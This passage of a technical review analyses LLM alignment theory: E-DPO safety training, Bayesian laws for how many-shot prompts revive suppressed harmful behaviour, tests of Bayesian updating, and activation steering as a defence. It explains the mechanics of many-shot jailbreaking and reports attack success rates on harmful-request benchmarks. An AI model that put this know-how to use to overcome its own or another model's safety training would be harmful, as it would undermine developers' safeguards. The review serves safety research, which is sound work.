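In their experiments, Su and colleagues applied the idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, and has the same ideal solution as RLHF. They trained one copy of a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model (7 billion weights) with DPO and another with the modified method, E-DPO.

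They tested the models with harmful requests from the AdvBench and HarmBench collections, both directly and with ten attack methods. The table gives the average share of requests that produced a harmful answer. MT-Bench measures general helpfulness in conversations on a scale up to 10.

| Model | HarmBench, attack success | AdvBench, attack success | MT-Bench score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 44.5% | 40.1% | 6.3 |
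| DPO | 42.0% | 28.4% | 6.8 |
| E-DPO | 37.0% | 20.9% | 6.6 |

E-DPO was safer than DPO on average in both collections. On HarmBench, all eleven attack methods succeeded less often against E-DPO, by between 1.75 and 10.5 percentage points. The smallest of these differences could be due to chance, but all eleven would be unlikely to favour E-DPO if the change had no effect.

Su and colleagues slightly overstate their results in their abstract, which says that E-RLHF outperforms RLHF on all the problems in both collections without sacrificing performance. On AdvBench, the two methods tied in two of the eleven comparisons, including direct requests, where neither model gave a harmful answer. E-RLHF's helpfulness score was 0.2 lower than DPO's, although still higher than the starting model's. The choice of prefix also matters, since with one alternative they tried, the average on AdvBench was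 slightly worse than with ordinary DPO.

Ordinary DPO was a weak baseline for safety, since it lowered the average on HarmBench by only 2.5 points. *BSO* (2026) describes other methods developed for safety: Safe RLHF, which trains a separate model to estimate the harm of an answer, and several methods that build a safety penalty into DPO. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares its own method with DPO and three variants, but not with E-DPO.

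*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) reports a larger improvement over DPO. Its method, POET, raised the share of safe answers from Mistral 7B on AdvBench to 82.1%, from 45.2% with ordinary DPO. The paper's explanation is that safe and unsafe answers usually differ in their first few words, such as the opening of a refusal. These results are not comparable with those for E-DPO, because the training data and the judge were different. After ordinary DPO, more than half of the AdvBench answers were unsafe in the test of POET, while Su and colleagues found no harmful answers to direct AdvBench requests.

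The E-DPO experiments support using a safer reference distribution to train a small model from 2024. They provide much less evidence for the theorem that inspired the method, because Su and colleagues did not measure the sizes of the two sets, κ or ε. Improvements on direct requests, such as the fall from 27.5% to 23.5% on HarmBench, can be explained without a theory of rewording, since they would also occur if the prefix simply gave the model a better example to imitate.

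## Fitting a Bayesian law to learning from examples in the prompt

Wolf and colleagues needed a separately fine-tuned proxy to estimate the prior weight of bad behaviour and the evidence each sentence supplies. Arora and colleagues try to estimate both from the model's behaviour alone. They put increasing numbers of examples of one behaviour in a prompt, record the probability the model assigns to the next example, and fit a formula derived from Bayes' rule to the resulting curve. This matters for safety because attackers can fill a long prompt with examples of an unwanted behaviour until the model continues the pattern.

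### From Bayes' rule to a learning curve

The components in this theory are tasks, a word that covers any consistent way of responding, such as filling in a personality questionnaire as a narcissist would. Suppose task m has prior weight ρₘ and gives each example the probability pₘ, whatever came before. A prompt with n examples then has probability pₘⁿ under task m, so by the reweighting rule the task's posterior weight is proportional to ρₘpₘⁿ. The model's probability for the next example is the average of the pₘ with these weights:

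P(next example | n examples) = Σₘ ρₘpₘⁿ⁺¹ / Σₘ ρₘpₘⁿ

The formula is short because Arora and colleagues treat all examples of a task as identical, so twenty different rude answers count as one rude answer repeated twenty times. Real examples also consist of several tokens and vary in how informative they are. Arora and colleagues therefore replace n with Kn, where K is an efficiency estimated from the data (K = 0.5 means that two examples count as one).

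For two tasks, let ρ be the prior weight of the task that the examples illustrate, p the probability of an example under this task, and q its probability under the alternative. Arora and colleagues write P⁺ and P⁻ for p and q. These are probabilities of a single example, not the desired and undesired components P₊ and P₋. If the examples illustrate bad behaviour, their P⁺ even belongs to the undesired component. With w as the posterior weight of the illustrated task, the log-odds are

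ln [w / (1 − w)] = ln [ρ / (1 − ρ)] + Kn ln(p/q)

Each example therefore adds K ln(p/q) to the log-odds. This corresponds to β in Wolf and colleagues' theory, with examples in place of sentences.

The next table uses K = 1, p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, so each example multiplies the odds by four. The numbers follow from the law and are not from the paper.

| Examples in the prompt | Posterior weight, ρ = 10⁻³ | Probability of next example | Posterior weight, ρ = 10⁻⁶ | Probability of next example |
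| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.000001 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.00006 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 13 | almost 1 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

About five examples overcome a prior of one in a thousand, and about ten overcome a prior of one in a million. Lowering the prior moves the curve to the right without changing its shape. A change in K ln(p/q) would make the curve steeper or flatter, and a change in p would raise or lower its final level. In principle, one can therefore tell from these curves whether alignment training has made a behaviour rarer, harder to bring out with examples, or less reliable once a prompt has brought it out.

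This works only if the curve covers enough of the transition. If the prompt is too short for the curve to level off, we can't read p from it, and different combinations of ρ, q and K can fit the visible part about equally well. Fitting gets harder with more tasks. For five tasks, the complete law has 31 unknown numbers, most of which describe how likely one task's examples are under another task. Arora and colleagues reduced the total to 16 by making many of these numbers share values.

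### Five hidden Markov models

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on artificial documents like those Xie and colleagues had used, drawn in equal shares from five hidden Markov models. They trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers and 8 to 114 million weights, using the same amount of computation for each. Each prompt contained short sequences from one of the five hidden Markov models, and they measured the probability of the correct last token in each sequence. Only networks with at least three layers learned from the examples.

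The competing formulas were a power law, a power law with limits at both ends, and a logistic curve in the logarithm of n. None of them assumes Bayesian inference. The errors in the table are root-mean-square errors divided by the average probability, so 0.05 means a typical error of about 5% of that average.

| Law | Error when fitted to the whole curve | Error when predicting the rest from the first 5% |
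| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian, 16 parameters | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |
| Bayesian, 31 parameters | 0.0269 | 0.1820 |

The Bayesian law was the best at predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning, but it had no advantage in describing a complete curve. When the laws were fitted to the first 5% of the curve, it predicted best for all five network depths. With the first 10% or 20%, it was best only for the two shallowest networks, and with 50%, only for the shallowest. Its success also depended on the merged parameters. The complete Bayesian law gave the worst predictions of all, so Bayes' rule alone doesn't explain the success.

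The fitted parameters are better evidence for the law than the errors are, because the true priors were known. The fitted priors were roughly equal, in line with the training data. K generally rose with the length of the examples, as expected if longer examples are more informative.

### Suppressing a task in small networks

Arora and colleagues used the same networks to test how alignment training changes the fitted parameters. They fine-tuned the networks on text from only one of the five hidden Markov models, then prompted them with examples from the other four to bring back the suppressed tasks. The fitted prior shifted abruptly towards the favoured task after a certain amount of fine-tuning, and this amount was greater for larger networks. Arora and colleagues conclude that a small amount of fine-tuning strongly changes the priors but not what the network has learned about each task.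 More fine-tuning also damaged what it had learned, so even a prompt full of examples no longer restored the old performance.

With DPO, they used text from the favoured hidden Markov model as the preferred answer and text from one of the others as the rejected answer. This changed the networks' knowledge of every task, and even lowered the probability of correct examples from the favoured hidden Markov model. DPO can have this side effect because its objective depends on the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, which can rise while both answers become less likely.

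These results support the idea that light fine-tuning changes only the priors, but they don't extend it to preference training, which developers commonly use for alignment. The law also became less accurate as training went on. Its error was about 0.03 to 0.05 with the least supervised fine-tuning and about 0.11 with the most. The competing laws deteriorated just as much. A fitted prior is less meaningful when the curve no longer has the shape the law assumes.

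### Models from 1 to 405 billion weights

Arora and colleagues then tested seven publicly available chat models from the Gemma and Llama families, the largest being Llama 3.1 405B. They used two reasoning tests, three of Perez and colleagues' personality questionnaires (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy), and harmful requests from HarmBench paired with compliant answers. For each model and dataset, they built 50 prompts with as many examples as fit in the context window, then discarded the last tenth of each prompt, where many models' performance deteriorated.

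The Bayesian law's average error was 0.163, compared with 0.160 for the logistic curve and 0.168 for the power law, and most of the differences between laws were not statistically significant. The error varied widely between datasets. On the questionnaires, where the model only has to answer yes or no, the Bayesian law's error for Llama 3.1 405B was at most 0.015. On the harmful requests, it was 0.35 for the same model and 1.2 for Gemma 2B, where the typical error was larger than the average probability. The other laws did no better on these requests.

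The paper's abstract says that in all cases the Bayesian laws accurately predict when suppressed behaviour will return, which is too strong for the harmful requests. Even for the questionnaires, the reported errors come from fits to complete curves, so they don't show that the first few examples would have been enough to predict the rest of the curve. The measure for harmful requests is also narrow, since it is the probability of one fixed phrase that might begin a compliant answer. A model can comply in other words, or begin with that phrase and then give a useless answer.

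### Does alignment change only the prior?

In the laws fitted to the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the aligned model had lower priors for harmful requests and for the three undesirable personalities. With enough examples, the posterior weight of these behaviours still approached 1 in both models. Arora and colleagues conclude that alignment only reduces the prior probability of harmful behaviour and leaves the model as able as before to learn it from a prompt. They suggest that developers may use too little computation for alignment, relative to pretraining, to change more than the prior.

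The eventual rise of the posterior only weakly supports this conclusion, because it follows from the law for any prior above zero, as long as p exceeds q. The experiment does show that the rise occurs within the context window. The other fitted parameters are more informative, and they changed considerably. The ranges for p in the table cover each personality trait and its opposite, which Arora and colleagues modelled together.

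| Dataset | K, base | K, aligned | p, base | p, aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
| HarmBench | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

On the questionnaires, K fell by more than half after alignment, while p rose from slightly above 0.5 to almost 1. Once the aligned model has identified a personality from the examples, it imitates that personality far more consistently than the base model does. Part of this difference may come from the base model's poor handling of long prompts. Its performance declined towards the end of them, and the law cannot represent that decline because its curve never falls, so the fitted p may be too low. On harmful requests, p fell by more than half, so alignment apparently reduced how often the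 model complies even after a very long prompt.

Wolf and colleagues conjectured instead that RLHF also raises β, the evidence per sentence. The fitted values of K and p don't show which is right, because the evidence per example also depends on q. On the Machiavellianism questionnaire, for example, q might be 0.5 for the base model, which would answer at random without examples, and 0.1 for the aligned model, which would usually reject the Machiavellian answer. The evidence K ln(p/q) would then be 0.160 × ln(0.62/0.5) ≈ 0.034 for the base model and 0.067 × ln(1/0.1) ≈ 0.15 for the aligned model. This more than fourfold increase is close to what Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama 2. If q were 0.3 for both models, the evidence would be about a third lower for the aligned model than for the base model.

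Comparing these results directly with the Llama 2 estimates would be risky in any case, because those are per sentence, while Arora and colleagues measured evidence per question and answer. But their data could allow a better test than either group ran, by comparing K ln(p/q) before and after alignment, with an estimate of its uncertainty, instead of comparing the parameters one by one.

### How fast the evidence grows

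The good fit of the competing laws is a further problem for the Bayesian law, because they approach their final level more slowly. Under the Bayesian law, the gap between the curve and its final level eventually shrinks by the same factor with each example, whereas under the power laws and the logistic curve it shrinks only as a power of the number of examples, n. In terms of log-odds, the evidence under these competing laws grows roughly with the logarithm of n, so each new example adds less than the one before.

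In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) chose a form between these two. In their formula, the evidence from n examples is proportional to n^(1−a), where they fit a to the data. With a = 0 every example counts equally, and with a = 0.5 the evidence grows with the square root of n. They tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with up to 128 examples from five personality questionnaires. Its predictions on held-out data correlated at 0.98 with the language model's behaviour.

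The fit is impressive, but the exponent does not come from Bayes' rule. Bigelow and colleagues first derive evidence that grows in proportion to n, then discount it because earlier measurements had shown slower growth. They also fitted the formula to averages over many prompts. The correlation does not test how the curve continues for prompts with more examples, because the held-out data differed in the strength of a steering vector, which in their model shifts the prior, and not in prompt length.

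A lower prior protects better when the evidence grows slowly with the number of examples n, as it does when evidence per sentence declines in the theory of Wolf and colleagues. If 25 examples overcome a prior of one in a thousand, then overcoming one in a million takes 50 examples when the evidence is proportional to n, 100 when it is proportional to √n, and about 625 when it is proportional to ln n. A prompt with 625 examples may not fit into a small context window. Arora and colleagues describe their results as evidence that alignment training does little for safety, but their own law supports this conclusion much more strongly than other laws that fit the same curves equally well.

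### The martingale objection

Arora and colleagues say that their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but don't prove it. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, argue that the interpretation is false. Their argument concerns exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. By de Finetti's theorem, a learner treats an unlimited sequence as exchangeable exactly when it makes the same predictions as a Bayesian who regards the observations as independent draws from one unknown distribution.

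Exchangeability implies the martingale property, which is easier to test. Suppose a learner predicts the next observation from some data, then generates further observations from its own predictions, adds them to the data and predicts again. The new prediction may differ from the original in a single run, but averaged over many runs it must equal the original, because the learner has received no outside information.

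For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads with probability 0.8 or one that does so with probability 0.2. A Bayesian learner predicts heads with probability 0.5. If it generates heads, its probability for the first coin rises to 0.8, and its next prediction is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it generates tails, its next prediction is 0.32. The average of these two predictions is still 0.5. A learner that went to 0.68 after heads but only down to 0.40 after tails would average 0.54, although it had received no new data. Falck and colleagues call such a change an introspective hallucination.

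Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. The data were coin flips, numbers from a normal distribution, and sentences stating whether patients had a symptom and a disease. Each model received a sample and continued it many times. They then checked whether the average drifted along the continuation and whether later changes correlated with earlier values. They compared the results with those of an ideal Bayesian predictor.

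With 50 coin flips in the prompt and 25 generated ones, most models except GPT-4 stayed within the range expected of the Bayesian predictor. Deviations were much more frequent with 100 generated flips. In the main test with normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed the test on patients. The larger GPT-3 model did better on coin flips than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Falck and colleagues suggest that this may be because the two newer models were instruction-tuned. If so, the Bayesian account fits aligned models least well, and those are the models that theories of alignment apply it to.

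Another test checked whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the Bayesian rate as the sample grew. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few flips. Mistral 7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

### What the objection refutes

Failures on long continuations are weaker evidence against Bayesian prediction than failures on short ones, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge. A model that departs from Bayesian prediction with probability 1% at each step, for instance by slipping into a different kind of text, does so at least once in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. Falck and colleagues therefore give more weight to short continuations. The failures with patients and with normally distributed numbers also occurred on short continuations, where accumulated slips explain them less well.

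The objection also affects some theories in this field more than others. When a distribution over whole texts is written as a mixture, the posterior weight of each component always has the martingale property. This is why a reply drawn from the mixture leaves the average weight of P₋ unchanged. The coin test also requires the prediction for the next flip to stay the same on average, which follows only if every component treats the flips as independent draws with fixed probabilities. A component that writes more and more heads as its text gets longer would fail the test, but it could still be part of a valid mixture.

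Wolf and colleagues do not assume fixed probabilities, so the violations found by Falck and colleagues do not invalidate Theorem 1. Arora and colleagues do assume fixed probabilities, since each task in their law gives every example the same probability. How much the violations matter for this law depends on how large the resulting errors are.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that a model whose predictions depend on the order of its examples can't be an exact Bayesian predictor. But they show how to measure, in bits, how much this order dependence increases the model's loss. The average loss from using one arbitrary order equals the loss of a predictor that averages over all orders plus the extra loss from not averaging.

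In their tests with Qwen2.5, the models predicted only slightly worse than the ideal Bayesian predictor. After 256 coin flips, the 7B model lost 0.020 bits per flip relative to that predictor, and the 14B model lost 0.011. With four possible symbols instead of two, the losses were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These figures include a slight smoothing of the models' probabilities. On a harder task, predicting the next number from pairs of related numbers, the 7B model lost 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 after 100.

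Chlon and colleagues also considered a simpler explanation, that the model copies the frequencies in its prompt. A predictor that copies frequencies gives zero probability to any symbol it has not yet seen. Qwen's predictions were closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the frequency-copying ones, and the difference was largest when there were few examples. Arora and colleagues did not make this comparison, and their rival laws describe curves without specifying how a learner would produce them.

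However, a small average loss is less reassuring for alignment than for prediction, because the average covers ordinary sequences and orders, while an attacker can choose the order that works best. A model can be nearly Bayesian on average and still respond to a few arrangements of the same examples in a way that no Bayesian law predicts.

### Later tests of updating

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test, previously run on artificial data, to multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3 7B answer the same question many times in a row, keeping the earlier answers in the context. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. Falck and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, in which models rarely failed the test on short runs of coin flips but failed more often on long ones. The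 results may differ because Falck and colleagues started their models with 50 observations in the prompt, while Kim and colleagues started theirs with none.

Giving the model a few independently generated answers at the start reduced the drift, and so did fine-tuning it to make its early predictions match its later ones. The drift hurt accuracy on a test of common sense, where Llama scored 78% when asked directly but 50% under the repeated procedure. Five such starting answers restored its score to 78%. Kim and colleagues stress that a stable average is necessary for Bayesian prediction but doesn't prove it, since a model that ignored all new examples would also be perfectly stable.

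Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) examined the size of the updates in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They found that language models broadly follow Bayes' rule when they see flips of a biased coin, and that the models' errors come mainly from poor priors. The flips in the prompt also outweighed explicit instructions about the coin's bias. This favours a law in which examples eventually overcome any prior, though a coin's bias is much simpler than a chatbot's conduct.

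*BayesBench* (2026) is less favourable to the law. It showed models 100 coin flips one at a time in a conversation and asked for a prediction after each. The predictions moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1. Updating at the wrong speed can't explain the larger models' predictions, because no choice of the efficiency K would make the ideal predictor behave like them. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 76/102 ≈ 0.745, and counting every flip ten times would raise this only to about 0.75.

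The theoretical results have not closed this gap. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) analyses a simplified transformer that, unlike real language models, gives equal attention to every part of the prompt. Real models' sensitivity to order is much of what the martingale tests detect.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) reports that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs in context, but improve drastically when they can reason at length and run code. In one test, a model had to identify a fictional protein from a series of experiments with known probabilities, so its answer could be compared with the correct posterior. Modern reasoning models computed the posterior exactly in simple cases and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. With code, they could also approximate posteriors that have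 no exact formula.

These are beliefs about a problem that the prompt describes, whereas the law of Arora and colleagues describes how the model's own way of responding changes. A model may calculate the protein's probabilities correctly because it knows Bayes' rule, even if its own behaviour doesn't follow that rule when a prompt contains examples of bad behaviour. Connecting the two would require repeating the questionnaire experiments on reasoning models and checking whether giving them time to reason changes ρ, K or the final level p.

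## Steering activations instead of prompting

Developers can also intervene inside the network while it runs. As a model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Activation steering adds another list of numbers, the steering vector v, to the activations at one or more layers:

new activations = old activations + m·v

The number m is the steering strength, and a negative m steers in the opposite direction. A common way to construct v is to average the activations over texts that show some behaviour and subtract the average over texts that don't. The model's weights stay the same, and the developer can change m from one request to the next.

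### Why the theorem about prompts does not carry over

Theorem 1 of Behavior Expectation Bounds concerns a single distribution P. A prompt conditions P, but steering replaces it with a new distribution, and the reweighting rule doesn't relate the two. The new distribution may have different components, or the same ones with different weights.

However, a model steered with a fixed vector at a fixed strength is still a distribution over texts, so the theorem can apply to it, as it can to a model with a filter. Steering avoids the theorem only if it violates one of the theorem's conditions, or if the developer chooses m after seeing the prompt.

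### A lower bound on good behaviour

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derive a guarantee for steered models. In the simplest case, the answer is a single token that scores +1 or −1. The token's logit is r·u, where r is the final list of activations and u is a vector belonging to the token. If steering changes r by δ, it multiplies the token's probability, before rescaling, by e^(δ·u). The guarantee needs two assumptions:

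- The length of δ is λm, so it grows in proportion to the steering strength.
- Measured along the direction of δ, the vector of every good answer lies more than Δ beyond that of every bad answer.

Steering then multiplies the odds of a good answer by at least e^(Δλm). Since the odds are (1 + B)/(1 − B) for a behaviour expectation of B, this gives

B(steered model) ≥ tanh(Δλm/2 + arctanh B₀)

Here B₀ is the behaviour expectation after the same prompt without steering, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1. The printed theorem has Δλm, but its proof gives Δλm/2. With Δλ = 0.3, B₀ = −0.5 and m = 2.5, the printed version guarantees a behaviour expectation of at least +0.20, while the corrected version guarantees only −0.17.

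Wolf and colleagues conclude that a large enough vector produces a good answer after any adversarial prompt, but the required strength depends on the prompt. If P₋ always answers badly and P₊ always answers well, each sentence from P₋ adds about β to the log-odds of a bad answer, while each unit of steering strength is guaranteed to remove only Δλ. With β = 6 and Δλ = 1, each further sentence in the prompt calls for six more units. The corollary stating the conclusion omits this dependence because it assumes only that B₀ is below some negative number, whereas the calculation also needs a limit on how low B₀ can go.

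Long answers need still more strength, because every token has to be good. For an answer of N tokens and a permitted failure probability ε, the sufficient strength is

(1/Δλ)(ln [(1 − B₀)/(1 + B₀)] + ln N/ε)

With 200 tokens, B₀ = −0.5 and ε = 0.05, that is 9.4 for Δλ = 1 and 31 for Δλ = 0.3.

The first assumption becomes doubtful at such strengths, since Wolf and colleagues make it only for small vectors. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that a transformer's output approaches a fixed limit as m grows, because a normalisation step before the last layer cancels the vector's length. Bad tokens keep some fixed share of the probability in this limit, so the behaviour expectation need not approach +1. The output also no longer depends on the prompt, which protects against attackers but makes the model useless.

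### What steering costs, and where it pays

To measure the cost, Wolf and colleagues consider questions unrelated to the steered behaviour and define helpfulness as the probability of the correct answer, which is P₀ without steering. They assume that the vector moves the log-probabilities of the likeliest answers at random, so some wrong answers gain on the correct one and others lose. The gains outweigh the losses, because the average of eˣ and e⁻ˣ is at least 1 + x²/2. In simplified notation, their bound is

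P(correct) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + τ(1 − P₀)(1 + ν²m²/2)]

The constant ν measures the size of the random movements, and τ, which is at most ½, measures how loose the bound is. If the calculation covers the T most likely answers, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2/T.

An upper bound on helpfulness cannot show that the loss of helpfulness is small. It therefore does not support Wolf and colleagues' argument that small vectors are worthwhile because alignment improves linearly with m while helpfulness falls quadratically. With τ = ½, the bound does not fall below P₀ until m exceeds √2/ν, which is between 2.1 and 4.3 for the values of ν they fitted, so for smaller vectors it is compatible with any loss or none.

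The assumption of random movements supports the quadratic claim better than the bound does. Suppose a question has two possible answers and steering adds noise with standard deviation sm to the log-odds of the correct one. Upward and downward movements are equally likely, so their linear effects cancel in the average over many questions. For small m, the average loss is then about

½P₀(1 − P₀)(2P₀ − 1)s²m²

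Steering with strength m gives a guaranteed gain in behaviour expectation of about ½Δλ(1 − B₀²)m. If this gain is Am, the loss in helpfulness is Cm², and a developer values one unit of helpfulness as much as q units of behaviour expectation, then the gain outweighs the loss as long as m is below A/(qC). The net gain is largest when m is half that value.

The next table uses Δλ = 1, B₀ = −0.5, P₀ = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the value of s that Wolf and colleagues measured for Llama 2 chat. Its values come from the formulas without the approximation for small m.

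| Strength m | Behaviour expectation, at least | Average probability of a correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Increasing the steering strength from 0 to 1 raises the guaranteed behaviour expectation by 0.45 and lowers helpfulness by about one percentage point. Increasing it from 3 to 5 raises the expectation by only 0.22 and lowers helpfulness by about seven points.

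Small vectors are much less useful against a successful jailbreak, because 1 − B₀² is close to zero when almost every answer is bad. In the earlier example, four sentences raised the odds of P₋ to at least 400 to 1. Bringing the behaviour expectation back to zero would take a strength of about 6, which is beyond the last row of the table.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) searches for the layer and steering strength that give the largest gain in each behaviour while keeping capability losses within a limit, then tests the choice on separate data. It presents steering as limited by this tradeoff between behavioural gain and capability loss, rather than as a universal way to control behaviour.

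### Measured curves

Wolf and colleagues steered the base version of Llama 2 13B towards refusing harmful instructions and rejecting racist statements, and the chat version in the opposite directions. They obtained each steering vector from 128 pairs of contrasting texts, using the direction along which the activations differed most. They tested the models on 100 harmful instructions and 100 racist statements. As steering strength increased, the behaviour expectation followed an S-shaped curve, and a strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse its sign in every case.

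Helpfulness was also measured while steering with the same vectors, using multiple-choice questions about international law, medical genetics and computer science. The probability of the correct option was highest near m = 0 and fell towards one in four, the level of random guessing, at greater steering strengths. Scores on programming problems also peaked near zero. The decline was still modest at a strength of 2.5, so these experiments had a useful range of steering strengths. The paper also reports results for Llama 3.1 8B.

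The curves have the predicted shapes, but they are only a weak test of the guarantee. Fitting the printed formula to the behaviour curves gave Δλ between 0.5 and 3, while estimating it from the final activations gave 0.1 to 0.4. Even the lower estimate is too high, because it uses the distance between the average good and bad tokens, and the theorem needs the smallest distance. A guarantee computed in advance would therefore be much weaker than the observed effect.

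In the test with harmful instructions, the model always produced its most likely token. Each instruction therefore switches between refusal and compliance at some threshold of steering strength, and the smooth curve mainly shows how these thresholds vary across instructions, as Wolf and colleagues explain in an appendix. They used plain requests rather than jailbreaks, so the experiments do not test the claim about adversarial prompts.

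Taimeskhanov and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the harm from steering grows quadratically. They analyse a simplified network that has learned its training data perfectly, and show that its average prediction loss rises in proportion to m² when m is near zero. Unlike the helpfulness bound, this result gives the size of the harm, not just a limit on it. They also measure the loss of eleven language models on a million tokens of web text. The loss is U-shaped around m = 0 and levels off at large strengths, in line with their theory.

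### Steering as a change of prior

Bigelow and colleagues combine steering with the Bayesian treatment of examples in the prompt. They assume that each concept, such as a psychopathic persona, has its own direction in the activations, nearly perpendicular to all the others. The model's log-odds for the concept then change linearly along that direction. If w is the posterior weight of the concept after n examples, their formula is

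ln [w / (1 − w)] = b + km + cn^(1−a)

Here b is the prior log-odds, and the last term is the same discounted evidence as before. The steering term km does not depend on the examples, so it acts like a change in the prior.

For each model and questionnaire, they fitted the four constants to 725 averages, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 prompt lengths. On held-out strengths, the correlation was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. It was 0.96 for a task with swapped sentiment labels, but 0.87 for concepts that the model already favoured without examples, such as an interest in science.

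These correlations are somewhat flattering, because many of the averages are close to 0 or 1 and therefore easy to predict. Predicting where the behaviour changes is harder. The formula puts the crossover, where w = ½, at

n\* = [−(b + km)/c]^(1/(1−a)) examples

The predicted crossovers correlated with the observed ones at 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. This is good evidence that steering and examples have additive effects on the log-odds, at least on average and for moderate strengths. It is weaker evidence for Bayesian inference, since any logistic regression on m and n^(1−a) has the same form.

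The next table shows how the crossover moves for the made-up values b = −6, k = 2, c = 1 and a = 0.5. The entries are values of w.

| Examples in the prompt | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 36 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

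With no examples, raising m from 0 to 1 has almost no visible effect. With 16 examples, the same change raises w from 0.12 to 0.50. Bigelow and colleagues describe the line of crossovers as a phase boundary and warn that behaviour may change suddenly there. In the formula, the change is steep but continuous. In practice, a test far from the boundary is a poor guide to how much a slightly longer prompt or stronger vector will change behaviour near it.

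The formula also implies that steering is a limited defence. In the table, steering with m = −1 delays the crossover from 36 examples to 64 but doesn't prevent it, because a fixed vector removes a fixed amount of log-odds while the evidence keeps growing. This is compatible with Wolf and colleagues' guarantee, in which the developer can choose the steering strength after the attacker has chosen the prompt.

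### Where the linear model breaks down

For Llama 3.1 8B, Bigelow and colleagues found the predicted effect only for steering strengths between −3 and 3 on the questionnaires about psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on two about moral nihilism. At much larger strengths, the probability of the answer that matched the persona moved towards 0.5, even with many examples in the prompt, whereas a stronger prior should push it towards 0 or 1. Steering had no clear effect on one other model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

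Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, found a similar limit on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, at the layers Bigelow and colleagues had used. They compared the probabilities of two opposite answers to the same request. The log-odds between the answers changed linearly at small steering strengths, then flattened. They used the total probability of the two answers to measure coherent output. It was highest near zero strength and declined with stronger steering. They saw the same pattern when they scaled up weight changes from fine-tuning, so the breakdown is not limited to steering vectors.

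Averages can also hide failures on individual inputs. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, report that standard steering vectors shift behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. A direction is sharp if the effect on behaviour curves especially strongly when the vector changes slightly along it. Steering along sharp directions reversed the intended effect on 53% to 100% of inputs in every condition they tested. For such inputs, Wolf and colleagues' margin Δ does not exist, and a single constant k cannot describe the effect.

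*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) offers a reason for some of these failures. A steering vector averages the differences between many pairs of texts. Steering works less well when these differences point in inconsistent directions, because no single direction then represents the behaviour well.

### Separate components or a direction?

Bigelow and colleagues describe a concept and its complement as competing hypotheses, like the two components of a mixture. But steering can produce the same curves in a model whose behaviour simply varies along a direction.

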